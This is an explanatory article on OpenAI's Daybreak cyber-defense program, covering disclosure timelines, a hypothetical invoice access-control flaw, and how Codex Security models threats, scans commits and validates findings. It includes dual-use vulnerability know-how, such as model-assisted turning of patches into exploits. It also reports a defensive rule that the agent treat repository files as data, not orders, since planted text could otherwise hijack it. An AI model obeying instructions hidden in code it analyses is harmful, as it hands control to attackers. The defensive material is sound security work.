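# OpenAI's Daybreak cyber defense initiative: its launch on GPT-5.5 in May 2026, how it works and whom it helps

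## Vulnerabilities, patches and AI agents that read code

On 11 May 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced Daybreak, its effort to use AI models to find flaws in software, write fixes and check that the fixes work. At launch, Daybreak combined three levels of access to the company's model GPT-5.5, the coding agent Codex with its security tool Codex Security, and a group of security companies. Anthropic, a rival developer, had announced a comparable program, Project Glasswing, about a month before. There were already customs in the field for who hears of a flaw first, how long it stays secret and who has to repair what. A single hypothetical flaw can illustrate most of them.

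### From a coding mistake to a private report

Suppose a few thousand firms have installed the same open-source billing program, whose code anyone may read and use, on their own servers. Their customers log in to see what they owe. One customer opens her bill and notices that the address in her browser ends in `invoice=1041`. She changes the last digit to 2, presses Enter, and sees a stranger's bill.

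Behind the page, the program does this:

```
invoice = find_invoice(number)
show(invoice)
```

The programmer made sure that only logged-in visitors could reach the page but forgot to check that the visitor owned the invoice. One more line of code would have stopped the visitor. The omission is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone do what its owner did not permit. Programmers call this type an insecure direct object reference, because the number in the address refers directly to an object (the invoice) and the software doesn't check the visitor's right to it.

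*Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*, by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its American and Australian partners, describes such flaws as common and hard to prevent after development. Each application has its own rules about who may see what, so no ready-made library can supply the missing check. In 2019 one such flaw helped expose more than 800 million personal financial files, including bank statements, at a US company. CodePath's teaching guide *Insecure Direct Object Reference* places these flaws under broken access control, the top category in the security foundation OWASP's 2025 list of web-application risks.

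Suppose a security researcher finds the flaw. She sets up her own copy of the program, creates two accounts, gives each an invoice, and shows that the first account can open the second account's invoice. An exploit is any code or sequence of steps that uses a vulnerability. Hers is a proof of concept, a minimal exploit that shows a vulnerability is real. A thief's exploit would be barely longer, with a loop that counts up from 1 and saves every invoice it receives.

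Until she tells the maintainers, the flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability they don't yet know about. Maintainers are responsible for a software project and decide which changes enter it. In open source, they are often volunteers.

If she posted her discovery on the project's public bug tracker, thieves could read it as soon as the maintainers did. Researchers therefore practice coordinated disclosure: they report a flaw privately and publish it only after a fix or a deadline. For example, reports under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws that the company finds in other people's software, typically include a summary of the impact, the affected versions, and steps to reproduce the problem or a proof of concept. A security engineer reviews each report before the company sends it, usually to the vendor's security mailbox or through a private channel on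 the code-hosting site GitHub.

Around this time the flaw may also get a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. CVE is an international catalogue in which each identifier references one specific vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *Terminology*. CVE-2026-5194, for example, is a flaw in the cryptography library wolfSSL. The number lets the maintainer, the makers of security scanners and a firm's own technicians be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Authorized organizations assign the numbers under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024). The organization with the most appropriate scope, often the product's supplier, gets the first opportunity and can assign a number before a fix exists.

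Many flaws never get a CVE number. The rules advise against assigning one to a flaw in a product that was never publicly available, and OpenAI (2025) generally assigns them only to flaws in software it distributes, not to those on its own servers. If the billing program had run only on its authors' website, they could have fixed the flaw for everyone at once, and it might never have appeared in the catalogue. A count of CVE numbers therefore misses many of the flaws a company finds in its private code.

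### The 90-day period

Researchers who report a vulnerability have usually given the vendor 90 days before publishing it. Without a deadline, the vendor could leave the report unaddressed indefinitely while customers remained at risk without knowing it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on that program, describes the convention as publication 90 days after discovery or, if a patch arrives sooner, about 45 days after the patch.

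Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for zero-days, did much to make the 90-day deadline standard. From 2021 it gave vendors 90 days to produce a fix and users another 30 to install it. Project Zero and Anthropic both changed their rules in November 2026, as Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* and Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) set out.

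| Who reports the flaw | Period before publication | Planned change | If attackers already use the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days, patched or not | 60 days from 2 February 2027; 30 days from 3 January 2028 | 7 days |
| Anthropic | 90 days | For reports from 1 January 2027: 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws, 45 for others | 7 days |
| OpenAI | No fixed period; usually with the vendor's consent | None in its 2025 policy | May publish without consent |

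Anthropic argues for shorter disclosure periods because a bug that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Ninety days made sense, it says, when a flaw could be expected to stay private for months. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how, in April 2026, the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let shoppers at an online store check out for zero dollars, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. This is a single case, but Anthropic and Project Zero, which see many more reports, describe the same trend. Neither gave a rate for it when announcing its new deadlines.

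Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, the announcement of Project Zero's new rule, relays vendors' warning that abruptly shortening the disclosure period would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. Vendors might also rush to repair whatever had a deadline ahead of more serious bugs, or decide that they could not meet the deadline and stop trying. Project Zero therefore chose to shorten the period in steps. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI had instead left its timelines open-ended because it expected AI to find more bugs, and more complex ones, that take longer to resolve properly. The two camps differ in their guesses about how many strangers will find a flaw during the wait, compared with how many machines will still lack the fix when it ends.

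### Why a patched flaw stays dangerous

The maintainers of the billing program confirm the report and add the missing line. That change is the patch. Suppose it takes them 14 days, the average Anthropic gave in May 2026 for serious bugs found by its model Claude Mythos Preview. They release a new version and, in an advisory, urge users to update.

Each firm's server still runs its old copy of the program, which still shows strangers' invoices. Willis (2025) of Project Zero wrote that, for the user, a flaw is fixed only when the update is on the device. The time between the release of a fix and its installation is the patch gap. It grows when the software is part of another company's product. If an accounting company has built the billing program into its own product, it must take in the new version and ship it before any of its clients can install the fix. Willis calls this delay the upstream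 patch gap. To warn such companies early, Project Zero now discloses within about a week that it has reported a flaw. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists, for instance, a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks that the team reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027 and no technical detail.

The release of a patch can make matters worse for a firm that has not installed it. Anyone can compare the old code with the new and see from the added line which check was missing. An attacker then no longer has to discover the flaw and can look for firms still running last month's version. This comparison used to take skill and patience, and experienced people needed days to turn a patch into an exploit. With a language model's help, Anand produced a working exploit in 30 minutes from the published changes in several security patches to React, a widely used web framework. Silvanovich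 considers it reasonable, if imperfect, to assume that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as its patch is released.

That is why Project Zero dropped its extra 30 days, which in Silvanovich's view had come to offer a false sense of secrecy. Under the current rule, it would publish the invoice flaw on day 90 even if there were no patch. If the patch came on day 14, firms would have 76 days to install it before the details were published. Under the 30-day rule planned for 2028, they would have 16 days. A firm that cannot update at once has other options, such as temporarily switching off the invoice page.

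### How people found flaws before AI agents

The oldest method is to read the code. A reviewer who knows that invoices are private has a fair chance of noticing that the page never checks whose invoice it shows, because she compares the code with what it is supposed to do. But careful reviewers are scarce, large programs run to millions of lines, and a missing check is easy to overlook. Organizations can also hire outsiders to attack the finished system, which is called penetration testing, but CISA acknowledges that some may not be able to afford it.

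Static application security testing (SAST) examines code by fixed rules without running it. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) explains the usual procedure. The tool identifies a source of untrusted data, such as text that a visitor typed, and traces the data through the program. If the data reaches a sensitive operation, called a sink, without being cleaned first, the tool reports a possible vulnerability. This method catches many real bugs quickly and at scale.

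Static analysis is less good at judging whether the cleaning works. In OpenAI's example, a site checks a web address against an approved list and then decodes it. The code contains a check, but the decoded address may differ from the one that passed. Express, another web framework, had a flaw of this kind in 2024. The invoice flaw is difficult for a different reason. It has no dangerous sink, because the page is supposed to fetch invoices by number. OpenAI had a product to promote when it made this argument, though it also acknowledged that static tools remain valuable. CISA, which has no product to sell, recommends automated code analysis against flaws like the invoice one. The two positions are compatible, because a static tool can enforce a rule that every page showing an invoice must call the ownership check, but only after someone has thought of the rule.

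Fuzzing, by contrast, runs the program. A fuzzer sends it large amounts of random or slightly damaged input and watches for crashes, which makes it good at exposing code that mishandles malformed data. It would miss the flaw in the billing program. If it happened to send the number 1042, it would get back a correct invoice with no sign of failure, and detecting the flaw requires information that the invoice belongs to somebody else. Scanners that probe a running website from outside have some of the same limitations. CISA warns that not all of them can detect insecure direct object references, and that those that can may need special configuration and custom rules.

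### What turns a language model into an agent

A language model on its own only reads and writes text. If someone pasted the invoice page's code into a chat window, the model might well point out the missing check. But it could not open the program's other files to see whether the check happens elsewhere, or try the attack. To do either, it needs a harness, which is software that lets it read files, run commands and use tools over many steps. A model and its harness together are called an agent.

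The harness runs a loop, which OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes for the company's own coding agent. It combines the user's request with other instructions and sends the text to the model, which returns either an answer for the user or a tool call, a request for an action such as opening a file. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the text and sends everything back for another round. According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, the model does the reasoning at each step, while the harness executes commands, collects their output and manages permissions. Since a model can take in only a limited amount of text, the harness also has to manage what that text includes, a problem that InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) highlights.

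An agent examining the billing program might start by listing the files and opening the one that handles invoices. It searches for places where the program checks whether the visitor owns the record, and finds this check on the address and payment card pages but not on the invoice page. To confirm the possible flaw, it writes and runs a short test with two accounts, in which the first customer requests the second customer's invoice. The program returns the invoice. The agent adds the missing line and runs the test again, and the program denies the request.

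The agent uses existing methods. It reads code as a reviewer would, runs the program as a fuzzer would, and can also call a static analyzer or write a small fuzzer of its own. Its advantage is that it can use the result of one step to choose the next. Testing matters as much as reading, because the flaws a model reports can be false and somebody has to check them. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that open-source maintainers faced a deluge of low-quality bug reports written by AI. Codex Security therefore tries to reproduce a suspected flaw in an isolated container, though OpenAI states in the tool's *FAQ* that it does not replace manual review.

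OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) describes models that can work by themselves for hours or even days. OpenAI has also observed that existing models show stronger hacking ability in elaborate harnesses that spend more computation on each task. A security test score therefore applies only to a model in a particular harness with a particular computing budget, and the same model may do better or worse in a different setup.

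### One request, two purposes

The maintainer of the billing program might start this process by typing "find vulnerabilities in my code." A thief who downloaded the program might type the same request, and the files and the missing line would be identical. OpenAI uses this request to illustrate the problem of dual use, which arises when the same ability serves both protection and attack. The word "my" doesn't prove that the user owns the code, especially when the code is open source and anyone may copy it.

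A thief's work looks like a maintainer's until late in the process. Both need to find the flaw, and both need an exploit to be sure that it is real. Their work differs only afterwards, when the maintainer writes a patch and the thief runs his script against a firm that has not installed it. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* says that defensive and offensive work often rely on the same knowledge and techniques.

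A model that refused every such request would block the maintainer as well as the thief, and OpenAI concedes that restrictions of this sort have long hindered good-faith work. Refusal might not delay the thief for long either. In February 2026, OpenAI expected that many models with strong hacking skills would soon be widely available from different developers, including some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If the request alone doesn't reveal the user's intent, the developer has to consider who is making it, and OpenAI began to offer vetted defenders models that refuse fewer security requests.

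## What OpenAI announced on 11 May 2026

OpenAI launched Daybreak on Monday, 11 May 2026, with a web page, some posts on X and a few short videos. The name covers the company's existing models, its Codex tools and its security partners, and OpenAI released no new model that day. Willie Tejada, an executive at the cloud-security company Aviatrix, called Daybreak "a platform play, not a model announcement" in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches 'Daybreak' to Help Build Secure By Design Software*.

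Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that AI was "already good and about to get super good at cybersecurity," according to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*. Gizmodo's *‘Daybreak’* reports that he also said OpenAI would like to start working with as many companies as possible.

### What customers could ask for

OpenAI made its main claims on its launch page, *Frontier AI for cyber defenders*. It said its models would pick out the most serious threats, cut hours of analysis to minutes, and write and test patches in the customer's own repository, where a project keeps its code and the history of its changes. Customers could also "verify every fix," because OpenAI's tools would send the results, with evidence fit for an audit, to the systems customers use to track repairs. Such evidence might show that a patch for the billing program had passed its tests, but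 not that the few thousand firms running the program had installed it.

OpenAI published no error rates with these claims. In *OpenAI Daybreak Aims For The Agentic AppSec Workflow*, an analysis for the research firm Futurum, Ashley (2026) complained that buyers had no prices or accuracy benchmarks.

DIGIT's *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak* describes one of the videos, in which ten subagents (helper agents that each take part of a job) scanned a codebase, fixed the flaws they found and added tests to catch them if they came back. Infosecurity Magazine describes two other uses. Agents could sort a backlog of known flaws by severity and propose changes for the worst of them. They could also look up new CVE entries, work out whether the business was affected and search its logs for signs of an attack. OpenAI chose these demonstrations, so they don't show how often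 the agents fail.

The launch page had two buttons at the top, "Request a vulnerability scan" and "Contact sales." Gizmodo found that the first led to a short, undemanding form. Help Net Security noted in *OpenAI’s Daybreak uses Codex Security to identify risky attack paths* that OpenAI didn't disclose the price of a scan.

OpenAI did publish prices for GPT-5.5, charging $5 for a million tokens of input and $30 for a million tokens of output, a token being a word or a piece of one. Forrester's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model* predicted that Daybreak would raise security budgets. The research firm guessed that a very large company might budget between $250,000 and more than $2 million for each major body of code in 2027, on top of its existing security tools. Token prices alone don't explain that figure. Forrester supposed that a full scan could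 use millions of tokens. Ten million would cost between $50 and $300 before surcharges, so a weekly scan of that size would cost less than $16,000 a year. Forrester's estimate must assume much larger scans, a great many repositories or charges for something other than tokens.

### Which parts already existed

Nearly everything under the new name had been announced in the previous seven months.

| Date | What OpenAI announced | Its place in Daybreak |
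|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | Aardvark, a security agent, in private beta | Became Codex Security |
| February 2026 | Trusted Access for Cyber | Governs who gets the more permissive models |
| 6 March 2026 | Codex Security, in research preview | The security agent |
| 14 April 2026 | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Forerunner of GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The main model |
| Late April 2026 | A cybersecurity action plan | The argument for wide access |
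| 7 May 2026 | GPT-5.5-Cyber, in limited preview | The most permissive model |
| 11 May 2026 | The name Daybreak and scans on request | New |

The method was the oldest part of what OpenAI announced. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes an agent that wrote a threat model of a repository, covering what the system does, what it trusts and where an attacker could enter. Aardvark then looked for flaws, tried to trigger them in an isolated environment and attached a patch for a person to review. It had already run for several months on OpenAI's code and that of a few outside partners. In March 2026 OpenAI renamed it Codex Security and opened it to customers on several paid ChatGPT plans, free for the first month.

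OpenAI had also set the access rules before the launch. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) promised a program for vetted defenders, which OpenAI opened two months later. Four days before Daybreak, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out the same three access levels as the launch page, in almost the same words. OpenAI had trained the new GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer security requests, and didn't expect it to beat ordinary GPT-5.5 on every test. By then OpenAI had also released a plugin that put Codex Security inside the Codex app and command-line tool.

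Daybreak added a single place to ask for all this and invited companies that had never dealt with OpenAI's security programs, but it gave the models no new abilities. The single place to ask may matter commercially, since buyers no longer had to know which of several schemes to apply to.

### The 3,000 fixed vulnerabilities

Some accounts of the launch included a figure from April. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says Codex Security had "contributed to" over 3,000 fixed vulnerabilities of critical or high severity since its recent launch. If that means the March preview, the tool had been out for less than six weeks. Ashley wrote that OpenAI credited GPT-5.4-Cyber with contributing to the fixes, but the model can't have done so, because OpenAI released it on the day it published the figure.

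The figure of 3,000 fixed vulnerabilities is plausible, because OpenAI counted 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings in outside repositories in a single month of the earlier beta. But "contributed to" could mean that the tool found the flaw, wrote the patch, or only helped someone who was already working on it. OpenAI didn't say which, or how it confirmed that a flaw was gone. The figure is better evidence that customers acted on many of the tool's reports than that 3,000 vulnerabilities were fixed on the machines attackers might have targeted.

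### The action plan

OpenAI had made the political case for Daybreak about two weeks earlier in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan with five parts: wider access for defenders, coordination with governments and other companies, protection of the models against theft, monitoring of how customers use them, and help for ordinary people. In the last part, OpenAI says people send ChatGPT more than 15 million messages a month asking whether something is a scam.

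OpenAI's main argument in the plan is that powerful models shouldn't go only to "a very small number of approved partners." It again expects strong hacking ability to spread quickly beyond a few laboratories. Criminals will use whatever models they can get, and even a middling one helps them. If most defenders have to wait in the meantime, they lose time they could have used to repair their systems. OpenAI didn't name Anthropic, whose Project Glasswing admitted only selected organizations.

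The strength of this argument depends on how long the lead lasts, which OpenAI did not estimate. A narrow release gains little if attackers will have comparable models within months, but if they will need years, it leaves time to fix the most important software first. OpenAI also rejected unrestricted release. It wanted stronger vetting for more powerful or permissive models, and about a week later it limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders responsible for critical infrastructure. Its disagreement with a small, selected program was therefore about how many defenders to admit and how soon.

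OpenAI acknowledged in its plan that many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities lack the staff to run such models themselves, so it proposed to reach them through security vendors and other intermediaries. A form for requesting a scan doesn't solve this staffing problem, because someone still has to read the results and install the fixes.

### "Resilient by design"

OpenAI wrote on the launch page that software should be "resilient by design." It contrasted this with only finding and patching flaws, but did not define the phrase.

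Suppose an agent has added the missing ownership check to the billing program's invoice page, and next month a programmer builds a page for receipts and forgets the same check. Patching would fix the second flaw only after someone found it. A more resilient design would send every request for a customer's record through one piece of code that always checks ownership, so the programmer's mistake wouldn't expose anyone's receipts.

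In April, OpenAI had described the more modest aim of finding and fixing security problems while developers were still writing the code, instead of relying on occasional audits. It called this a shift toward "ongoing, tangible risk reduction." Daybreak could help with that aim from the first day, because Codex Security could examine each new commit (a saved change to the code) and the plugin let developers run security checks in the tool they already used.

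Ashley nevertheless judged Daybreak to be "continuous in intent, periodic in practice." A company submitted a repository, received its results and later repeated the process. He thought continuous protection would require connecting Daybreak to the steps where a team reviews a change, builds the program and runs it. This describes the scans on request fairly but gives too little weight to Codex Security, which had watched for new commits since it was called Aardvark. Still, reporting a flaw in a commit doesn't necessarily stop the commit from reaching customers. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced a new version of the plugin on 22 June, and one of that version's stated purposes was to automatically prevent new vulnerabilities from reaching production, the systems that customers use. That suggests the May version did not fully do this.

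The launch offered much less for the larger aim. Of the activities OpenAI listed, threat modeling comes closest to design, because it identifies what a system trusts before anyone looks for bugs. A team could use the result to reorganize its program. But Codex Security derived its threat model from existing code and then proposed patches to that code. OpenAI announced no tool in May for rebuilding software to make a whole type of flaw impossible. Ashley also pointed out that an AI product includes prompts, model weights and agent instructions, which may not fit neatly in a code repository, and that OpenAI hadn't explained how Daybreak would protect them.

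### How the press and analysts read it

Most reporters treated Daybreak as a reply to Anthropic. Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) called it "clearly the company's competitor" to Project Glasswing. News outlets had made similar comparisons before OpenAI announced Daybreak. Semafor compared GPT-5.4-Cyber with Anthropic's model in April, and Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) described GPT-5.5-Cyber as a Mythos rival on 7 May.

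Reporters disagreed about how open Daybreak was. CIO Dive described it as publicly available, while The Next Web's *OpenAI launches Daybreak to take on Anthropic’s Mythos in cyber defence* (2026) reported that access was tightly controlled. Both were partly right, because any company could request a scan and GPT-5.5 was on general sale, but OpenAI vetted those who wanted the permissive versions. Gizmodo found the open invitation refreshing after the alarm over Glasswing. The Next Web thought OpenAI was selling Daybreak more on how well it fit companies' existing work than on its ability to find flaws.

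Forrester expected companies to keep the security tools they already owned. Conventional scanners use no tokens and leave the model free for difficult cases. Keeping a separate scanner also means that the system writing the code isn't the only one checking it. Forrester thought penetration testers were at greater risk, since a single test by people can cost $50,000 to $150,000. Gartner's *OpenAI Daybreak vs. Anthropic Mythos* called the launch an "early but notable shift" and warned that its guidance would change as more information came out.

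Security practitioners raised problems that a better model wouldn't necessarily solve. Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium told Infosecurity Magazine that finding vulnerabilities faster worsens the bottleneck in fixing them. Many organizations struggle with monthly patches, and she expected dozens or hundreds of small ones a week. David Stuart of Sentra, which sells data security, warned that an agent with access to a company's code and build systems becomes another target for attackers. Both work for companies that sell products in these areas, but OpenAI largely agreed with Bischoping's point within six weeks, writing that patching had replaced discovery as the bottleneck.

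### What the name covered by November 2026

By November, OpenAI was using Daybreak to sell, subsidize and sometimes first release its security models. In June it had added a more capable GPT-5.5-Cyber, a partner program and Patch the Planet, which funds researchers to help open-source maintainers fix flaws. In August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools* (2026), it split Daybreak into two tiers, Daybreak Blue, which offers the mainline models for common defensive work, and Daybreak Red, which offers specialized models for more sensitive jobs. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed $1 billion in subsidized access, which the company wanted defenders to use within six months. Water and electricity operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers had priority.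 Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) points out that the money is credit for OpenAI's own products, so a water utility couldn't use it to hire someone to install patches. OpenAI counted 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces at the time, and soon afterwards offered Daybreak Blue to every verified US government entity at half price. On 5 November it released a new model, GPT-6 Cyber, first to a limited number of Red customers, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). NATO was also a user, consuming up to 300 billion tokens a month according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*.

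## How Codex Security finds a flaw and confirms it

OpenAI offers Codex Security as a cloud service and as a plugin. The cloud service connects to a team's GitHub repositories and scans them. The plugin runs inside Codex on code the user has opened, and OpenAI's *Codex Security plugin* describes it as a separate product. Both write a threat model, look for flaws and try to reproduce them. OpenAI has published the plugin's instructions to the model, which give more detail on judging findings than the cloud service's documentation does.

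Suppose the maintainers of the billing program connect its repository to the cloud service before anyone has noticed that the invoice page lacks an ownership check.

### A temporary copy of the code

The service first copies the repository into a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. According to OpenAI, each analysis or validation job runs in a temporary container, which the service destroys after extracting the results. Because a test exploit runs on a copy, the maintainers would lose no data even if it deleted every invoice it could reach.

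Working on a copy also limits what the agent can find out. It can read the code that logs customers in, but it can't check how a particular firm has set up its server or whether the firm has put another layer of protection in front of it.

Codex Security can produce findings from the code and its history alone, without building the program first. Building turns source code into a runnable program, often by compiling it and downloading other people's libraries, and it can fail for many routine reasons. OpenAI doesn't restrict the programming language, but says that results depend on how well the model reasons about the language and framework.

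### Writing the threat model

The service next builds a threat model. It prompts the AI model to summarize the program's architecture and the entry points that matter for security, and to classify the repository by type. It then runs several specialized extractors and merges the results into one overview, which it uses throughout the scan.

The overview can be short. In OpenAI's *Improving the threat model*, the sample is four sentences long. OpenAI recommends that a threat model cover untrusted inputs, assumptions about login, sensitive data and the areas the team wants reviewed first. It should also name the trust boundaries, the points where a request passes from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. For the billing program, it might read:

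> This web application shows customers their bills. Customers log in with a password and can then view invoices, addresses and payment cards. The browser sends the number of each record, and a customer can change that number. Login identifies the customer, but each page must check that the record belongs to her. Staff may view all invoices. The ownership checks are the first thing to review.

The fourth sentence matters most for the invoice flaw, because the agent has to learn that customers may see only their own bills. It could infer this rule from the address and payment card pages, which do check the owner. If the programmer had forgotten the check on every page, the code would contain much less evidence of the rule, and the first draft might describe a program in which any customer may read any record.

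The maintainers can correct such a draft. OpenAI advises teams to edit the threat model first when findings miss the areas they care about or turn up in unexpected places. Some users paste the text into Codex, improve it in conversation and paste it back. The changes apply to future scans. A maintainer can also add facts that the code doesn't contain, for example that most firms put the billing program on the open internet. But a careless edit could hide a flaw. If someone wrote that every logged-in user was a trusted employee, the agent could reasonably dismiss the missing check.

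In the plugin's instructions (Tessl's *threat-model* is a copy), OpenAI tells the agent to describe the architecture as it actually is and to keep hypotheses separate from findings. At this stage, "The invoice page may lack an ownership check" is a hypothesis. The agent must also treat the repository's contents as material to analyze, not as instructions that can change its task. Otherwise, anyone who can add a file to the project could use it to give the agent orders. OpenAI gives a milder example when it argues against starting from a static-analysis report. The model reads programmers' comments but doesn't necessarily treat them as true, so a comment claiming that some code has no bug shouldn't stop the model from finding one.

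### Scanning the commits

When a team first connects a repository, the service scans its history for existing flaws. OpenAI says this takes several hours for some repositories and several days for larger ones. Later scans are usually faster because they focus on new commits.

The agent checks each commit against the whole repository and the threat model, as OpenAI explained when the tool was still called Aardvark. Suppose a 40-line commit added the invoice page to the billing program three years ago. Those lines look harmless on their own and become suspicious only when compared with the address page and its ownership check. The cloud service can also scan the full repository instead of individual commits, according to OpenAI's help article *Codex Security*.

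The cloud service reviews commits after the team merges them into the project, while the plugin has a separate mode for reviewing a change before the merge.

OpenAI chose not to start the agent with a static analyzer's report, partly because the report would draw it back to places another tool had already checked. The agent follows a path through the code and, where it can, extracts a small piece to test with its own fuzzer. When it is hard to tell which inputs can pass a check, the agent can use Z3, a program that works out whether any values satisfy a set of conditions. These methods suit flaws such as integer overflows, where a number grows too large for the space reserved for it, but would help little on the invoice page.

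The scan produces a list of suspects, which the model ranks by their likely impact. An entry for the invoice flaw might look like this:

| Part of the finding | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Description | A logged-in customer can read another customer's invoice by changing the number in the address |
| File and location | The two lines of the invoice page that fetch and show the record |
| Root cause | The page never compares the invoice's owner with the logged-in customer |
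| Criticality | Critical |
| Validation status | Not yet validated |
| Suggested remediation | Check the owner before showing the invoice |

The one missing line creates an insecure direct object reference. OpenAI's severity rules for the plugin, which Kortix's *attack path analysis* reproduces, often support a critical rating for such a flaw if it is trivial to exploit or breaks the boundary between separate customers. If the flaw exposes fewer records, or only those of people within the same organization, the rating is more likely to be high. The billing program numbers its invoices in order, so a thief could collect them all by counting. If it gave each invoice a long random code instead, the flaw would be much harder to exploit and a critical rating would be difficult to defend.

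Users can change how critical a finding is rated, and Codex Security can use the correction to refine the threat model for later scans.

### Reproducing the flaw

Up to this point, the agent has mostly read code. In validation, it tries to trigger the flaw. It uses a clean container because leftovers from the search, such as an altered file or a logged-in staff session, could make an attack appear to work when it would fail for an outsider.

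For the billing program, the agent could repeat the two-account test with invoices 1041 and 1042. A careful test would use three requests. Logged in as the first customer, the agent requests her own invoice, 1041, and gets it, which shows that the program is running properly. It then requests 1042 and gets the second customer's invoice, which reproduces the flaw. Finally, it logs out and requests 1042 again, and the program asks for a password. This shows that the login check works and only the ownership check is missing.

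Codex Security records the commands it ran, their output, the test results and the exit codes, and it attaches this record to the finding. For the second request, the record might include:

```
command:   python test_invoice_owner.py
output:    logged in as customer A
           requested invoice 1042: status 200
           invoice belongs to customer B
exit code: 0
```

An exit code is the number a program returns when it finishes, and zero normally means success. This test succeeds when the attack does, so a zero here means the attack worked. Readers of the record also need the command and its output, because a zero from a different test could mean that the page was safe.

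OpenAI defines good evidence in another of the plugin's instruction files, a copy of which appears in Tessl's *validation*. Before testing anything, the agent writes a rubric of up to five criteria for the suspected flaw. It identifies the input an attacker would control and the conditions the attack requires, then chooses the strongest realistic test method. If the suspected flaw corrupts memory, the agent tries to crash a version of the program built for debugging. If the project already has tests for the relevant code, the agent can add a small one. For a flaw behind a web page, it sends a request through that page, as an attacker would.

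The agent should also test the original program rather than an imitation. If it copied the two lines of the invoice page into a new script and showed that the script returned any invoice, it would prove very little, because the real program might check the owner before reaching those lines. Logging in as staff would also prove little, because staff are allowed to see every invoice.

OpenAI says the cloud service can test suspected flaws in the running system if a team gives it an environment tailored to the project. This testing should reduce false positives and can produce a working proof of concept. The default container may be enough for a small web application, but a program that depends on several databases and an outside payment service probably needs a tailored environment.

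If the attempt fails, the finding stays on record as unvalidated, and the logs show what the agent tried. OpenAI often says that validation happens before a finding reaches the user, but it also lists validation status among a scan's outputs and says elsewhere that the service validates "high-signal" issues when possible. A team should therefore check each finding's status before assuming that the agent has reproduced it.

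### Suspected, validated and exploitable

A flaw is suspected when the agent finds a reason in the code to think it exists, and validated when the agent reproduces it in an isolated environment. It is exploitable only if a realistic attacker can also reach it in a deployed system.

A validated flaw may not be exploitable in every installation. One firm might run the billing program behind a gateway that lets customers request only their own invoices. The gateway isn't in the repository, so the test in the container succeeds even though the attack would fail at that firm. At a firm without the gateway, anyone with an account could read other customers' bills. Codex Security can't determine from the code how each firm has installed the program, but the maintainers can describe a typical installation in the threat model.

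After validation, the plugin assesses exploitability in a step called attack-path analysis. The agent traces how an attacker would reach the flaw, which privileges they would need and what they would gain. It must also look for the strongest evidence against exploitability, such as that only administrators can open the affected page. Missing proof that a page is on the public internet doesn't by itself disqualify a finding. But a high or critical rating requires a credible path and a major impact, and OpenAI asks whether a serious auditing firm would stake its reputation on the rating. This step should eliminate bugs with no security consequence, even if the agent reproduced them.

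In OpenAI's *Triage a backlog*, which covers a plugin mode for sorting findings that a team already has, "confirmed" means that evidence in the repository shows an attacker can reach the flaw and cross a security boundary. Codex doesn't run any code in that mode. If whether an attacker can do this depends on how the program behaves when running, Codex marks the finding "needs_review" and recommends validation. A finding "confirmed" in triage may therefore never have gone through the kind of test that "validated" implies.

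### When the project will not build

Now suppose the billing program needs a payment library that the maintainers keep on a private server. The container can't download the library, so the build fails and the program never starts. The agent therefore can't create two customers or request anybody's invoice. The flaw is still exploitable at any firm that has a working copy and no gateway, but the agent hasn't validated it.

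Under the plugin's instructions, the agent may not count a failed build or a missing library as evidence against the flaw. It should find out why the build failed and whether some part of the original code can still run. For example, it might replace the payment library with a dummy, since the invoice page doesn't take payments. If that requires too much work for the flaw in question, the agent traces the code instead and records exactly what it could not prove. OpenAI's first hard rule is "Do not imply validation happened when it did not."

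Tracing the code gives strong evidence that the invoice page is flawed, because its two lines don't check who owns the record. A competent reviewer could be nearly certain within minutes, provided she also confirmed that no earlier part of the program checks ownership. Reading the code is less conclusive for many memory errors, whose effects can depend on the compiler and on what is stored next to the damaged data.

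A team that read only validated findings would miss the invoice flaw, but treating every unvalidated finding as urgent would bring back the false alarms that validation is meant to remove. The team can use the logs to decide which unvalidated findings to check first. In the cloud service, a finding can remain unvalidated because the attack ran and the program resisted it, or because the attack never ran. Findings whose attack never ran deserve a person's time sooner, because there is no evidence either way, whereas a resisted attack is some evidence that the code is safe.

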